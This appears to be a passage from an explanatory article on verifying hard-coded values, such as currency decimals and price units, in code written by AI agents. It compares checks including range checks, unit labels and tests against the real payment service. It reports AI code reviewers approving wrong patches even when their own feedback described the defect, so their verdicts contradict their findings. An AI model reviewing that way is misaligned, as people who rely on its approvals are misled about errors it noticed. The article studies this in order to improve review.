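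The reviewers often described the defect and approved the patch anyway. The three models approved wrong patches 290 times across all the settings. Their feedback described the defect in 111 of these reviews and part of it in another 64. AI models also did this classification, and no person checked it. The reviewers may have treated the behaviour as not required by the bug report, or underestimated the problem.

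Someone who looked only at the verdict would miss these warnings. Reading the comments could help, but the researchers did not categorize the feedback on correct patches that the models approved. If that feedback contains just as many concerns, a person can't use the comments to tell which approvals to doubt.

The trial did not test embedded facts separately, and without the internet the models could not have looked up the number of fils in a dinar. Memory was an unreliable substitute for looking facts up. Opus approved 71% of the wrong patches when it seemed to rely on remembering Django's real fix, compared with 46% in its other reviews, though the problems in the first group may have been harder. No people took part, so the study can't show whether these reviews would help people catch more errors. AI reviewers with access to the whole project also did badly on the false statements in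 agents' instruction files.

### Checks that don't depend on what the reviewer knows

Software can compare a value with something outside the change, so that the reviewer doesn't have to recognise the error. None of the trials above tested this with constants. The table therefore shows what each kind of check should do with three of the earlier examples, based on how it works:

| Check | Dinar with two decimals | Minimum charge of 100 forints instead of 175 | cbETH priced at $1.12 |
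|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinned library version** | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| **Comparison with published data** | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the data include the feed's unit |
| **Unit check** | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| **Range check** | Depends on the shop's prices | Misses it | Catches it |
| **Test against the real service** | Catches it if the test reads the final charge | Catches it if the test order is between 100 and 175 forints | Catches it if the test compares the result with the market price |
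| **Source cited beside the value** | Depends on someone opening it | Depends on someone opening it | Depends on someone opening it |

Pinning a version means naming the exact release of a library that a project uses. This prevents unexpected changes and lets a program compare the version number with the registry. This comparison corrected most of the outdated versions in the study of Claude and DeepSeek agents. But pinning can't correct a currency table typed by hand. If the currency decimals come from a library, pinning preserves any mistakes in that release until someone upgrades.

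A schema, which lists the types and values that a file may contain, would accept the wrong dinar entry if it allowed any whole number from zero to four. It has to give the right value for each currency. A test can do the same job:

```python
def test_decimal_places() -> None:
    for currency, places in DECIMAL_PLACES.items():
        assert places == published_places[currency]
```

`published_places` must come from the payment service's own list, because ISO 4217 differs from the payment services' lists for some currencies. If the agent that wrote the table also typed this list from memory, the list may repeat the table's errors, and the test would miss them. Somebody still has to find the right list once for each service, instead of at every review.

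A unit check attaches a label such as "dollars per cbETH" to each number and rejects combinations whose labels don't match. At Moonwell, it would have rejected a price in ether where the program needed dollars, if someone had labelled the feed correctly. It wouldn't catch the dinar error, because the function converts dinars into a number labelled "fils" but uses the wrong factor. Adding the labels also takes programmers time, and a wrong label could make the check reject correct code.

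Whether a range check catches the dinar error depends on how much the shop's prices vary. If orders range from 5 to 40 dinars, the error produces charges of 0.5 to 4 dinars, so a check that rejects anything under 5 would catch every one. If orders range from 2 to 200 dinars, an order of 150 becomes a charge of 15, which is within the normal range. A range check can catch every tenfold undercharge only if the largest normal order is less than ten times the smallest. A narrower range catches more errors but also rejects more genuine discounts and unusual orders. The program must also check the amount the customer paid, because its own record still shows the correct 12.34 dinars.

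A test against the real service can settle whether the recipient uses Stripe's convention or Tazapay's. The test places an order for 12.34 dinars through a trial account and compares that amount with the one on the receipt. A receipt for 1.234 dinars would mean the code used the wrong convention. A test that only checks that the service received the number 1,234 is circular again. Tests against the real service are slower than tests with mocks, and they fail when the service is down, even if the code is correct.

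The simplest remedy is to put a link and a date beside each constant:

```python
# Decimals from the payment service's currency page, 4 December 2026
"KWD": 3,
```

With the cited page open, a reviewer only has to compare two numbers, which people did fairly well in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. But a citation can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, as incomplete comments did with programmers. An AI agent may cite a real page that gives a different number, and a reviewer who sees the link may assume that somebody has checked the number. Checking also takes time. If each look-up takes a minute, a table of 30 currencies takes half an hour. A program could open the links and compare the numbers instead, though it would raise a false alarm whenever a page moved or changed its layout.
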